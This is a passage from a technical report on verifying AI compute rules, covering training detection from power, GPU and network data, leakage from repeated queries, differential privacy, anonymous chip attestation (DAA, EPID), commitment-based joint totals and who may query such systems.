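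More frequent power readings show training directly. When many chips train one model together, they compute for a fraction of a second, then exchange results, which uses less power. This cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the cycle in the power supply of a whole facility. The cycle's frequency drifts as chips heat up or network links become congested, so the detector uses a method from sonar for tracking a slowly changing frequency. With five minutes of readings, it caught at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the periods without training.

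Detection worked only if the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over half a second or less. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A designer can use this limit to protect an operator, because a meter that reports once a minute can't pick up the rhythm. It still shows the overall level of power, and so the probable start of a long run.

No one could rely on the detector yet. Kimpson and colleagues tested it on simulated power data, and they wrote the inference part of the simulation themselves without checking it against a real facility. Some lawful work, such as processing a large batch of requests overnight, may have a similar rhythm. A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period would mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent site, because a day has 288 such periods. Combining a full day of readings cut the rate to about 0.1% per day. The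 combined test still caught 87% of runs that used the best disguise they found. In a small-scale experiment, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% more compute.

An operator could also hide the rhythm with batteries that charge and discharge on every cycle. It might install them for the sake of the electricity grid, not to deceive anyone, but the verifier would still need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

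The frequency of the rhythm is sensitive because it varies with the size of the model, the hardware and how the developer divides the work among chips. The program that reads the meter should output only its verdict, not the frequency.

A sensor attached to a single chip picks up far more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 GPU and sampled it ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier using these recordings told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. They also recorded four ways of disguising training as inference, and tested each with a classifier that had learned from the other three. For three of the disguises,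 the classifier caught at least 99% of the training. The fourth mixed small updates to the model into ordinary inference, and the classifier caught it 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule that looked for the brief dip in power during each update. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

These results all came from a single chip, so the accuracy may not carry over to other hardware. The confidentiality problem is clearer, because Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals of this kind to reconstruct a model's architecture and even its weights. If the regulator can get its answer from a meter at the building's main supply, nobody should put probes on the chips.

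Power is a poor guide to the amount of computation when an operator cheats. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls, so the same power record can fit a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* measured this ambiguity on A100 GPUs. In the worst case, the record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster format. The researchers ran one schedule that hid at least 41%. With extra checks, such as re-running the declared work under the observed conditions, the worst case fell to 5.9%.

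If those shares held for the two-site operator, it could hide a 10^26 run in 115 days without the extra checks and in about 800 days with them. A competitor has an easier task than the regulator, because an honest operator does not try to disguise its energy use. A competitor could therefore probably learn a good deal about the operator's business from total energy, even though it is weak proof of compliance.

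### Accelerator counters and network records

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine counters that GPUs already report, including temperature, power, clock speed, memory use and utilization, and read them once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and five seconds of readings worked nearly as well as thirty. It did worse against evaders who had studied an earlier version, catching 43% to 87% of the training when their evasion method was new to it. The largest machines tested had eight GPUs, and the method assumes that the operator can't falsify the counters.

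It also flagged about 3% of other work as training. If South ran only inference, around 250 of its 8,192 chips would be flagged as training at any given moment, so a rule based on this classifier would need to allow for some false positives.

The counters contain no model weights, training data or code, which is why Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving. That may be enough for a tenant worried about theft. It doesn't help the operator much, because one of the nine counters measures utilization and the classifier's output shows what kind of work the site does. The counters can serve a confidential scheme only if the classifier runs inside the facility and the readings stay there.

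Network records show how the chips divide the work. A cloud provider sees which machines a tenant rents, but tenants often conceal how many jobs they run and how they configure each one. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) recovers both from records that network switches routinely produce. Each record gives the source, destination, size, time and duration of a transfer, but not its contents.

The method first puts any two GPUs that exchange traffic into the same group, because GPUs working on different jobs don't communicate. Traffic within a machine never reaches the switches, so the method uses the site's floor plan to merge groups that occupy the same set of machines. The sizes of the transfers then show how the developer divided the work among the GPUs. GPUs that split the model's layers among them pass each other small transfers of equal size, while GPUs that each hold their own copy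 of the model and combine their updates after every step exchange large transfers of varying sizes. The pauses between bursts of traffic show when each training step began and ended.

Jiang and colleagues found 19 separate jobs on 2,880 GPUs from one minute of records, and the people running those jobs confirmed them. On five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, the method classified every connection correctly. It estimated when training steps occurred with an error below 0.3%. The tests covered only internal customers, whose settings the team could check. An outsider might lack the floor plan, though a verifier with a network tap would probably have one.

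Recording less often would not help much. *TopoOpt* (2022) measured training jobs at Meta and found that the traffic pattern was identical in every cycle throughout a job. A minute of records can therefore reveal as much about the layout as a month of them. The measurements are old, and newer models may be less regular, but a designer should assume that even a short sample of network records exposes the topology. Encryption doesn't solve the problem either, because the method doesn't use the contents of the traffic.

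### How harmless answers add up

Even if these records stay in the facility and only short answers leave, a reader can combine the answers. Three examples involving the two-site operator show how.

**Threshold search.** A regulator knows that a run used between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. It may ask only whether the total passed a threshold, but it can choose the threshold each time. The run occupied all of North for 90 days and used 5.1 × 10^25 operations. The regulator first asks about 3.2 × 10^25, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and the answer is yes. It next asks about 1.8 × 10^26, and the answer is no. Each answer halves the remaining range on that scale. After seven questions, the regulator knows that the total lies between 4.87 and 5.14 × 10^25, a range less than 6% wide. If it also knows the number of chips and the length of the run, it can calculate that utilization was between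 38% and 40%, even though it never asked about utilization.

**Subtraction.** In March, the operator's three tenants use 15,500 accelerators at North, and the operator reports that total to the regulator. For a separate export-control report, it states that domestic customers used 13,500. Only one tenant is foreign, so anyone with both reports knows that it rents 2,000 accelerators. The same thing happens over time if the operator reports a total just before a tenant's contract ends and another just after. (If the reports carried device identifiers, the reader wouldn't even need the arithmetic.)

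Suppose a verifier reports every day whether any training run is using more than 1,000 accelerators. The answer changes from no to yes on April 3 and back to no on July 2, so a rival learns how long the run lasted. The rival also knows the number of chips to within a factor of 1.4 from satellite images, and can guess that utilization was between 30% and 50%. Multiplying duration, chip count and utilization gives an estimate of the run's total compute that is between about half and 1.75 times the true figure. The rival can also start preparing for a new model in April, months before its release.

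### Fixed questions, budgets and groups

If the rule itself limits the verifier to one fixed question, such as "has any run passed 10^26 operations?", the regulator can't search for the true value by moving the threshold. The drawback is that the regulator must amend the rule to ask anything else. A fixed question also still reveals when a run passes the threshold if the verifier answers it every day. If one run fully occupied North, the answer would change on day 177.

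Answering on a fixed schedule hides the exact dates. With quarterly answers, a reader knows only that the run began or crossed the threshold at some point in a 90-day period. The schedule must also bind the operator, because an early or late answer could reveal something.

Coarse bands, such as "between 15,000 and 20,000 accelerators", suit inventories, but they can still reveal more precise counts. If North expands into the next band, readers learn that it had almost exactly 20,000 accelerators at that moment. If another authority uses different bands, readers can combine the two. A site that falls in both "15,000 to 20,000" and "12,000 to 17,000" must have between 15,000 and 17,000. All authorities that receive inventory claims should use the same bands.

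A query budget limits how many answers the verifier gives about one secret. In the threshold example, the highest possible value would be about 32 times the lowest after one answer, 2.4 times after three, and 1.5 times after four. The designer should base the budget on the best-informed reader, even though a limit of three looks safe on those figures. A rival that had already narrowed the total to a factor of four would need only four answers to get within 10%. The budget must also cover all questions about the secret, whoever asks them, because two agencies with four questions each could share the answers and have eight.

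A minimum group size, the usual defense against subtraction, doesn't work on its own. If every total must include at least three tenants, a larger operator's totals for ten tenants and for nine of those ten would both be acceptable, but the difference would reveal the tenth tenant's use. The verifier has to apply the minimum to the difference between any two totals as well as to each total. It can therefore publish only one total for the two-site operator, which has three tenants. Even then, a tenant can subtract its own use from that total, and two tenants who cooperate can work out the third's.

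### Why noise fits badly

Differential privacy promises protection without anyone having to anticipate each attack. It is a mathematical limit on how much one party's data can affect a published result, and a publisher meets the limit by adding random noise. Take two versions of the data, D and D′, which differ only in whether one tenant is present. A method M satisfies the limit if, for every possible result r,

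Pr[M(D) = r] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) = r],

and also if D and D′ change places. For results on a continuous scale, probability densities take the place of probabilities. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, the tenant's presence can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so a reader learns almost nothing about whether the tenant is there.

The most common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution. The scale of the noise, which is also its average size, must equal the largest change one tenant can cause, divided by ε. Hiding a tenant with 2,000 devices at ε = 0.1 therefore requires a scale of 2,000 / 0.1 = 20,000 devices, but North holds only 16,384. The noise would be larger than North's total device count in 44% of releases, and if 15,500 devices were actually in use, almost a quarter of the published figures would be negative.

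Repeated releases weaken the protection. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for adding up privacy losses, 365 daily releases at ε = 0.1 have a combined parameter of 36.5. The tenant's presence could then change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 7 × 10^15, compared with 1.1 for a single release, and a limit that high gives no protection in practice. A reader can average the 365 figures, which cancels most of the noise and leaves a typical error of about 1,500 devices, less than the 2,000 the noise was meant to hide. More careful accounting lowers the combined parameter to about 14 if the operator accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails, but that still allows a factor of about a million. To keep the combined parameter at 0.1 for the whole year, the operator would need to add noise with a scale of 7.3 million devices every day.

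Noise is even less suitable for verdicts. If a yes-or-no answer depends on one tenant and must satisfy ε = 0.1, it can be correct at most 52.5% of the time. No regulator could fine an operator on that basis, and an operator that had broken the rule could blame the noise.

The method works well when each tenant is a tiny part of the total. As a fraction of the total, the noise is roughly the largest tenant's share divided by ε, so at ε = 0.1 it stays below 10% only if no tenant has more than 1% of the devices. A national statistic might meet that condition in a country with many small users. But much of the world's AI computing belongs to a few very large companies, and hiding their usage may require too much noise even in national totals.

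### When a safe answer comes too late

Regulators have good reason to resist coarse and infrequent answers, because a breach may be over before they hear about it. If the operator starts a run across both sites on January 1, the run passes 10^26 operations around April 28. With quarterly answers, the regulator finds out on June 30, when the run has reached 1.5 × 10^26. With annual answers, it finds out eight months after the breach, when the model may already be on sale. An answer that gives only a band from 10^25 to 10^27 would never reveal the breach.

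Part of the conflict disappears if the verifier checks often but reports rarely. The counting program inside the facility can update its total every minute and send a signed "no run above the limit" each quarter. It would send an alert between reports only if a run reached a warning level, such as 5 × 10^25 operations. At full use of both sites, that alert would arrive on day 59 and leave the regulator another 59 days to act. Operators with smaller runs would reveal nothing extra. An operator that crossed the warning level would reveal when it did so, which matters little if it was about to give notice of the run anyway. But an operator that meant to stop at 6 × 10^25 would reveal something the rule doesn't require it to disclose.

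Daily answers are harmless when every lawful operator must give the same one. If South has declared that it does only inference, the answer "no large training run today" reveals nothing new about it as long as it keeps to that declaration. The daily verdict in the earlier example leaked information because North was allowed to train, so either answer was lawful. A designer who needs fast detection should look for a question with only one lawful answer before adding noise or delay.

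The precision and speed a regulator needs depend on its purpose, and none of the purposes below requires a utilization figure or a network map to leave the site.

| Purpose | Sufficient precision | Timing | What a reader may still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of runs above 10^26 operations | Yes or no at the limit and at a warning level | Quarterly, with immediate alerts | When a large run reached the warning level |
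| Ban on training at an inference site | Yes or no | Daily | Nothing new about a site that complies |
| Export inventory | A ceiling, such as 20,000 accelerators | Quarterly | Little beyond what satellite images show |
| Limit on connections between chips | The largest group allowed, such as 128 | After any rewiring | That the site is unsuited to large training runs |
| National compute statistics | A total within about 10% | Yearly | The size of the national industry, and perhaps of its largest company |

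## Limiting linkage across devices, tenants and sites

A quarterly yes or no can reveal more than its content if the reader can tell which chips signed it. If answers are linkable, meaning that someone can match those from the same chip, tenant, training run or building, that person can piece together a history of the operator's business after a few years. A confidential scheme has to prevent most matching, but the verifier still needs some to count chips or add up the compute used in a training run that spans two buildings.

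### What ties two records together

The device's own certificate is the strongest link. Every report from an H100 leads back to a permanent identity key, so two reports from one chip can be matched even if they are years apart. Brickell and Li (2009) explain in *Enhanced Privacy ID* that giving each device its own certificate is secure and scales easily, but lets a verifier trace the device and everything the device authenticates. Intel, where both worked on security, had faced this problem before. In 1999 it gave its Pentium III processors a serial number that software could read, then removed the feature from later processors after privacy advocates objected.

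An identifier for a whole server links every chip inside it. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) describes a control that limits which programs can read a server's provisioning identifier, partly to prevent abuse in privacy-sensitive settings. A network address can also link a machine's replies until the address changes.

Reports can reveal which devices they came from even after all identifiers are removed. Suppose one eight-GPU server at North runs an old driver because a tenant's software needs it. If no other machine has that driver, every report that lists it comes from that server. Timing can also reveal groups of chips. If 2,000 devices stop replying in the same second and return together an hour later, they probably share a tenant or a power supply. Delay-based location checks add another clue by attaching a distance measurement to each reply.

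### What joined records show

Suppose a competitor obtained full inventories of North and South from March and June, with permanent identifiers. Of the 16,384 chips at North in March, 15,900 are still there in June, 300 have moved to South and 184 are at neither site. North also has 484 chips that were on neither list in March. The competitor now knows how many chips the operator bought for North, how many it moved to South, and that about 1.1% of North's original chips failed or went elsewhere in three months. From anonymous counts, it would have learned only that South grew by 300.

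Chip identifiers can expose tenants too. AI companies that rent confidential GPUs may show attestation results to their own customers. If the same identifier appears in one company's results in March and another's in April, anyone who kept both can infer that the companies rent from the same operator. If hundreds of identifiers move from the first company's results to the second's, the second company has probably taken over capacity that the first gave up.

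### Why a verifier has to link something

Suppose the verifier accepts signatures with no identifying information. It sends 16,384 nonces to North and receives 16,384 valid signatures, but one chip signing once a second could have produced all of them in about four and a half hours. A short deadline would help, but only by setting a minimum number of chips. If every answer had to arrive within ten seconds, the operator would need only about 1,640 chips.

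Brickell and Li describe the same weakness in a server that issues one cryptographic key to each genuine device. An attacker who extracts the secret from a single device can collect many keys if the server can't tell that the requests come from the same place. The server can cancel a misused key, but it can't find the attacker's other keys.

How much duplicate answers matter depends on the claim. They can't help an operator that says it has "at most 20,000 accelerators", because extra answers only make the site look larger. That operator would cheat by preventing some chips from answering. But duplicates help an operator that has to show it still owns 16,384 imported chips after secretly selling 500 of them. They also undermine the claim that 99% of devices run approved firmware, because one compliant chip could answer in place of all the noncompliant ones.

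A training run that uses both sites creates a different need for linkage. If North and South work on one model for 150 days, North performs about 8.5 × 10^25 operations and South about 4.2 × 10^25. Each site can truthfully report that it has performed fewer than 10^26 operations, but the run has used 1.27 × 10^26, so it required notice. Even a verifier that can identify every chip will miss this unless it knows that the work at the two sites belongs to the same run and adds the totals.

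### Direct Anonymous Attestation

In 2004, Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen proposed Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) for the trusted platform module, a small security chip in personal computers. DAA lets a chip prove that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without revealing which one it is, though a verifier can still detect repeated signatures. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes the scheme and the two simpler ideas it replaced.

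One idea for hiding which chip was in use was to put the same secret key in every chip. But once an attacker extracted the key from one chip and published it, verifiers could no longer tell real chips from fake ones. The other idea was to have a certification authority, which knew every chip's permanent key, issue certificates for temporary keys. The authority had to take part in every transaction, and sharing its records with the verifier would reveal the chip's identity.

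DAA avoids both problems by separating the moment when a chip identifies itself from the moments when it signs.

**Joining.** The chip generates a secret number, f, which never leaves it. It sends a commitment to f to an issuer, such as the manufacturer, and proves that it formed the commitment correctly. To show that the commitment came from a genuine chip, it also answers a challenge that requires its permanent key. The issuer then signs the commitment without learning f, and this signature is the chip's membership credential. The issuer knows which chip joined, but it can't recognize that chip's later signatures.

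Camenisch notes that an issuer may want to limit how many credentials with different secrets it grants to a single chip. A scheme that counts chips must limit each chip to exactly one secret, because a chip with two would count as two devices.

**Signing.** The verifier sends a nonce and a basename, which is a label for the context, such as "inspection of March 31". The computer around the chip hashes the basename to obtain a number, ζ (zeta). The chip calculates a pseudonym,

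N = ζ^f mod Γ,

where Γ (gamma) is a large public prime and "mod" means the remainder after division. The computer then disguises the credential with a fresh random value, so that it looks different each time. Together, the chip and the computer produce a zero-knowledge proof that they hold a valid credential and that the f inside it also produced N. The proof covers the nonce and the message, which here would be the chip's firmware measurements.

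The verifier checks the proof with a single public key for the whole group, confirms that ζ came from the agreed basename, and looks for other signatures with the same N.

The same basename and the same secret always give the same pseudonym. A different basename gives one that looks unrelated. A toy version with Γ = 23 shows the effect:

| | March, ζ = 2 | June, ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A, f = 4 | 2^4 mod 23 = 16 | 3^4 mod 23 = 12 |
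| Chip B, f = 7 | 2^7 mod 23 = 13 | 3^7 mod 23 = 2 |

If chip A signs twice in March, the verifier sees 16 twice. In June it sees 12 and 2, and without f it can't tell which came from the chip that produced 16 in March. With numbers this small, anyone could find f by trying every possibility. Camenisch suggests a Γ of 1,632 bits (about 490 decimal digits) and a secret of 208 bits.

Anonymity depends on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which implies that nobody can feasibly match such pseudonyms without the secret. A large quantum computer would break that assumption, so a state that stored the signatures might be able to link them decades later. This risk matters more for a military inventory than for last year's training schedule.

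In *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, Smyth, Ryan and Chen used automated reasoning to find that the original 2004 protocol had a privacy vulnerability an attacker could exploit just by eavesdropping. They repaired the protocol and showed that the new version is secure in an idealized mathematical model. Designers should therefore start from a corrected version.

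A dishonest issuer or host computer can break anonymity even when the protocol is sound. An issuer that formed its public key incorrectly might be able to link signatures, so Camenisch requires it to publish a proof that the key is correct. Each platform's owner, or one representative for all of them, needs to check the proof only once. Operators should also compare the keys their chips received, because an issuer could tell chips apart by giving each one a different "group" key. The host computer can break anonymity by adding an identifier to each message. In a data center, the operator owns that computer, so DAA can hide the operator's chips from a regulator but not a tenant's activity from the operator.

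### One basename per inspection

Camenisch leaves the choice of basename to whoever runs the scheme. A permanent basename would let the verifier track each chip for years under one pseudonym. With a new random basename for every signature, the verifier couldn't tell whether the same chip had signed twice. One basename per inspection is the best compromise for counting chips.

At the March inspection, every chip at North and South signs under the same basename. If the operator has all its chips, the verifier receives 24,576 signatures with 24,576 different pseudonyms. If the operator has sold 500 chips and made 500 others sign twice, the verifier still receives 24,576 signatures, but with only 24,076 different pseudonyms. It can tell that 500 chips are missing, but not which chips signed twice. In June, a new basename gives every chip a new pseudonym, so the verifier can't link a chip's June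 signature to its March one.

Both sites need the same basename. If North and South had separate ones, a chip could attest at North, be moved to South and attest again under a different pseudonym, and it would look like a second chip. Separate operators also need to share a basename, because otherwise they could lend each other chips undetected. A national regulator should therefore use one basename for every site in the country during an inspection.

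The operator needs protection from a verifier that reuses an old basename. If the verifier sent the March basename again in June, every chip would produce the same pseudonym as in March, and the verifier could match the two inventories chip by chip. The operator's software can prevent this by keeping a list of past basenames and refusing repeats. An export authority and a safety regulator should also use different basenames unless the law allows them to compare inventories.

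None of this hides the rest of the message, so the server with the old driver would still stand out, because its signed measurements would list that driver under any pseudonym. Camenisch describes an extension in which the issuer signs attributes along with the secret, and the device later reveals some and hides the others. This could help with facts that don't change. For example, a chip could reveal its model but not its date of manufacture. For firmware, it is simpler to let an attested program inside the facility read the measurements and release only the share that matched the approved list.

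The same program can count the pseudonyms, so they never leave the site. Anonymous signatures still protect the operator in that case, because someone who broke into the program's trusted execution environment would find pseudonyms that expire with the inspection instead of permanent identifiers.

### Batch keys, pseudonyms and Enhanced Privacy ID

Simpler methods protect some of the same information, but each gives up something a verifier or an operator needs.

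| Method | Shows duplicates within an inspection? | Who can follow a chip between inspections? | How to exclude one compromised chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent certificate | Yes | Anyone who sees the certificates | Revoke its certificate |
| Key shared by a batch | No | Nobody, though the batch stays visible | Reject the whole batch |
| New pseudonym from an authority | Yes, if the authority issues one per chip | The authority, or anyone with its records | The authority stops issuing pseudonyms to it |
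| DAA, one basename per inspection | Yes | Nobody without the chip's secret | Publish its secret, if someone has found it |
| Enhanced Privacy ID, one basename per inspection | Yes | Nobody without the chip's secret | Publish its secret or list a suspect signature |

Batch keys are the weakest choice for governance. If 10,000 chips share a key and an attacker extracts it from one, the regulator has to reject all 10,000, which could be 61% of North's chips. The batch may also identify the operator if the manufacturer sold all of it to one customer.

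Pseudonyms issued by an authority use ordinary signatures and are easy to build. They suit a domestic scheme in which the chip maker already knows who bought what. They fail between rival states because neither would let the other's chip maker hold a list that links every pseudonym to a device.

A sealed verifier could provide something similar for chips already in use. It would read each chip's permanent identifier, combine it with a random key generated for that inspection and store only the hash of the two. Each chip's hash would stay the same during an inspection and change at the next one. The key has to stay secret, since anyone who had it and a list of identifiers could recompute the hashes. Once the verifier erased the key, nobody could match the records. H100s sign with individual keys, so this approach is more practical for them than DAA, which would need support in the chip. But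 the operator would depend entirely on the verifier, which sees every identifier.

Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) is Intel's extension of DAA. Signing works in much the same way, with either a random base or one derived from the verifier's name. EPID differs mainly in how verifiers exclude a compromised chip.

### Excluding a compromised chip without naming it

An issuer can easily revoke a permanent certificate by publishing its number, but anonymous signatures carry no such number. DAA can exclude a chip whose secret, f, has become public, because anyone who knows f can calculate the chip's pseudonym under the current basename and reject any signature that matches.

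An attacker who has extracted a chip's secret, however, will usually keep it private. Brickell and Li (2007) point out in *Enhanced Privacy ID* that DAA with random bases can't exclude such a chip at all. With a named base, a verifier can reject the suspicious pseudonym, but it can't warn a verifier that uses a different basename, because the chip has a different pseudonym there. A regulator that uses a new basename for each inspection likewise couldn't recognize in June the chip behind a fraudulent signature it identified in March.

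EPID solves this with a list of suspect signatures. The regulator puts the March signature's base and pseudonym on the list. In June every chip has to prove, in zero knowledge, that its secret produced none of the entries. An honest chip can do this while staying anonymous, but the compromised chip can't. Brickell and Li also let the issuer exclude a chip that has already joined when the issuer learns it is compromised, which DAA did not allow.

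The number of statements each chip must prove rises with the length of the revocation list. With 100 entries, the operator's 24,576 chips would have to prove about 2.5 million statements at each inspection. Brickell and Li expect revocation to be rare, because a chip needs it only if someone has extracted its key. A stolen or resold chip is still genuine, so a smuggled accelerator would keep its membership, which is inconvenient for chip governance. A regulator could ask the issuer to revoke smuggled chips, but if the list grew to thousands of entries, checking it would burden every honest site.

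Publishing a chip's secret, f, also lets anyone calculate the chip's pseudonym under every earlier basename and search old inspection records for it. An operator whose chip was compromised would lose the anonymity of that chip's whole history. This is another reason to keep pseudonyms inside the facility.

EPID is designed so that nobody can open a signature and identify its signer. Brickell and Li argue that members should be able to tell from the revocation list whether anyone can trace them. This may be too strict for a regulator, which might need to examine the chip behind a suspicious answer. The operator may be able to identify the chip, because its computers relayed the signature, but the operator could be the party under suspicion. Camenisch describes an alternative in which the device encrypts its identity for a trusted third party and proves that it encrypted the right one. The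 third party could then reveal that identity if the device misused its anonymity. A treaty using this approach would need a third party that both sides trust with the identity of every chip.

### Why Intel moved away from group signatures

EPID shows that group signatures can work at scale. Intel said in 2016 that it had shipped more than 2.4 billion EPID keys since 2008. Intel also used EPID for remote attestation of Software Guard Extensions (SGX), its early trusted execution environment. A relying party sent the evidence to an Intel web service to be checked. Intel said the service was intended for privacy-focused uses on PCs and workstations.

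In 2018 Intel reported that large enterprises and service providers consistently asked to run their own attestation services. Intel's *Orientation Guide* of 2019 gave four reasons for offering an alternative. Some networks can't reach internet services while they are running, some organizations don't want to outsource trust decisions, some distributed applications work better without a single point of verification, and some environments have requirements that conflict with EPID's privacy protections.

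The replacement uses ECDSA, an ordinary signature method. A data center obtains a certificate from Intel for each of its machines, stores the certificates locally and verifies reports without contacting Intel each time. Third-generation Xeon Scalable server processors work only with this method, according to Intel's support page. An Intel representative wrote on the company's community forum that data center customers had moved to ECDSA because it gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure.

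Intel closed the EPID attestation service on April 2, 2025. It said that many products that used the service were no longer supported, and that newer ones worked only with the replacement.

None of these explanations involves a flaw in the signatures. Most of the customers were companies that owned the machines and probably wanted to know exactly which one had answered. In hardware verification, the owner wants to hide that from an outsider, so the case for anonymity is stronger than it was in Intel's market. The complaint about depending on Intel's servers still applies, so a new scheme should let verifiers check group signatures themselves. They need only the group's public key and the revocation lists to do this.

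But a designer can't count on chip makers to restore the feature on their own. Cloud customers drove the change, and regulators would have to create enough demand to reverse it.

### A joint total for North and South

Anonymous counting isn't enough for a run split between two sites, because the verifier also needs the total work done at both. The operator can supply a verdict on that total without disclosing either site's share.

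Suppose the counting program at each site works in units of 10^23 operations, so the legal limit is 1,000 units. After 150 days, North's total is 849 and South's is 425. Each program publishes a commitment of the form

C = g^x × h^r,

where x is the site's total, r is a large random number, and g and h are public numbers. The calculation takes place modulo a large prime. The random number matters because a regulator could otherwise try every total from 0 to 1,000 and see which one fitted. Nobody may know how g and h are related, or they could later claim that the same commitment contained a different total.

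The regulator multiplies the two commitments:

C(North) × C(South) = g^(849 + 425) × h^(r(North) + r(South)).

The result is a commitment to 1,274, though the regulator knows neither total. The operator, which knows both totals and both random numbers, then has to prove that the committed number is no greater than 1,000.

The operator can prove that the run is within the limit by using the unused allowance, which is 1,000 minus the combined total. If the run had stopped after 110 days, the totals would have been 623 and 311, leaving 66 units, or 0001000010 in binary. The operator commits to each of the ten digits, proves that each is a 0 or a 1, and proves that together they equal the unused allowance. The regulator learns only that the run is within the limit. After 150 days the allowance is −274, which ten binary digits can't express in this scheme, so the operator can't produce the proof.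 The regulator treats a missing proof as a breach.

Each site must also prove that its own total isn't negative. Otherwise South could commit to −300 and bring the sum down to 549. The digit-by-digit method is exact, but the interval proofs in Camenisch's chapter are too loose to use here. They keep the secret hidden by proving a much wider range than the true one, with a margin of 2^242 at the suggested settings. They can check that a secret has roughly the right length, but they can't distinguish 934 units from 1,274.

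The commitments have to come from the devices that did the counting, since a proof can't correct a false input. If the parties trusted the guarantee processors that Petrie and Aarne propose, the processors at the two sites could calculate the sum and sign the verdict without a zero-knowledge proof.

If different companies owned North and South, neither would want to show the other its total. They could send both totals to a sealed program or use secure multi-party computation, a family of methods that let several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. Comparing two totals with a limit is a small enough calculation for either approach.

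Chips that move between sites during a run can distort the sum. Suppose 2,000 chips work at South for 75 days and then at North for 75 days. If South reports their work up to the move and North later reads their full 150-day counters, the first 75 days are counted twice. That adds about 5 × 10^24 operations, or 4% of the run, and could make an honest operator appear to exceed the limit. If each site assumes that the other has counted those days, the same amount is left out. The counting programs can avoid both errors by giving each chip a pseudonym that lasts for the whole run. Such a pseudonym reveals more than one used for a single inspection, so it should stay inside the programs.

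### Knowing which work belongs together

The programs also have to decide which work to add together. The least intrusive way is to begin with a test that requires no information about tenants or individual runs. If all the training at both sites since the oldest current run began comes to less than 10^26 operations, no individual run can have passed the limit. With both sites fully occupied, this test works for 118 days, after which the programs need a label for each run.

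A random label for each run, shared by the sites that work on it, reveals less than a tenant's account number, which would link all of that tenant's runs. But an operator could stop a run at 9 × 10^25 operations, which North reaches in 159 days, save the model and continue training under a new label with the counter at zero. To prevent this, the counting program has to check whether a new run starts from a saved model and, if it does, carry the old total forward. The program has to compare the weights themselves, because the operator could change their hash by altering a single bit. Comparing the weights is only acceptable inside the facility.

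The operator could also give one run two labels, one at each site. A monitor on the connection between North and South could look for exchanges of training updates that don't match the labels. It would need to report only whether it found any. Slow or infrequent exchanges would be harder to recognize.

The same addition works for any number of registered sites, which matters because a developer could rent capacity from several operators and keep its use at each one small. Baker and colleagues include large, decentralized collections of chips among the hidden resources that verification has to rule out. If every operator in a country used the same run labels and units, the regulator could test their joint total as it does for North and South.

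### When the group has only one owner

A group signature hides which chip in a group signed. The issuer may have put millions of accelerators in the group, but the verifier usually knows more than the signature reveals. If the verifier sends its challenges to North, it knows that the signer is one of 16,384 chips belonging to a known company, so the signature hides which chip answered but not who owns it.

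The same is true of national reports. A treaty body might receive only an anonymous total for each country, but if the two-site operator is the only one in its country, a total of 24,576 accelerators reveals that company's inventory. Similarly, a report that one run exceeded the limit would implicate the company without naming it. Having two operators in the country would help little, because each could subtract its own count from the total to find the other's.

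Combining figures from several countries would protect inventories in statistics that don't need a national breakdown. Verdicts can't be combined this way, because a treaty body has to know which state broke the agreement, and a domestic regulator has to know which operator to investigate. For a country with only one operator, confidentiality therefore depends on how much the report contains and who receives it. A total rounded to the nearest 10,000 chips, sent once a year to a body that isn't allowed to publish it, would protect this operator better than a perfectly anonymous signature on the exact number.

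## Deciding who may query the system, and for what purpose

Rounding an operator's chip inventory to the nearest 10,000 protects the operator only if the recipient can't later ask for the exact number. A scheme therefore needs query rights, which are rules about who may ask which questions, how often, and what they may do with the answers.

A designer choosing how to assign these rights should check who learns of the query, who learns the answer, who can refuse the query, and who can shut the service down. A query can reveal as much as its answer. If an export authority asks about 2,000 particular chips at North, anyone who sees the request can guess that the tenant using them is under investigation.

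### Five ways to control the queries

| Who controls the queries | Who learns the answer | Who learns about the question | Who can refuse | Who can shut the service down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker runs the verifier | The chip maker, and anyone it shares the answer with | The chip maker; the operator if the maker tells it | The chip maker; the operator, by disconnecting | The chip maker |
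| Operator holds the evidence and exports signed reports | The operator and the recipient | The operator, always | The operator | The operator, or whoever signs the reports |
| Regulator queries directly | The regulator | The regulator; perhaps nobody else | The operator, by breaking the law or winning in court | The regulator |
| Independent or treaty body queries | The body; its members receive a verdict | The body and usually the state concerned | The state, if it accepts the political cost | Member states, by withdrawing money or access |
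| Several parties authorize each query | The recipient named in the request | Every party asked to approve it | Any party whose approval is essential | Enough parties to block approval |

A chip maker can start soonest because it already has the keys, the reference values and a relationship with every buyer. But it also sells chips to the operator, and if it could see that half of North stood idle, it would know how much the operator needed more chips when they negotiated the next order. The operator can disconnect, but when chips are scarce, the maker can penalize it through how it allocates them.

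An operator that holds its own evidence knows who is requesting it and can challenge an improper request before disclosing anything. But the party under suspicion then prepares the report, and an operator with 500 missing chips could leave them out. The request should therefore specify the devices, date and fields the report must cover, and the recipient should count any device omitted from the report against the operator.

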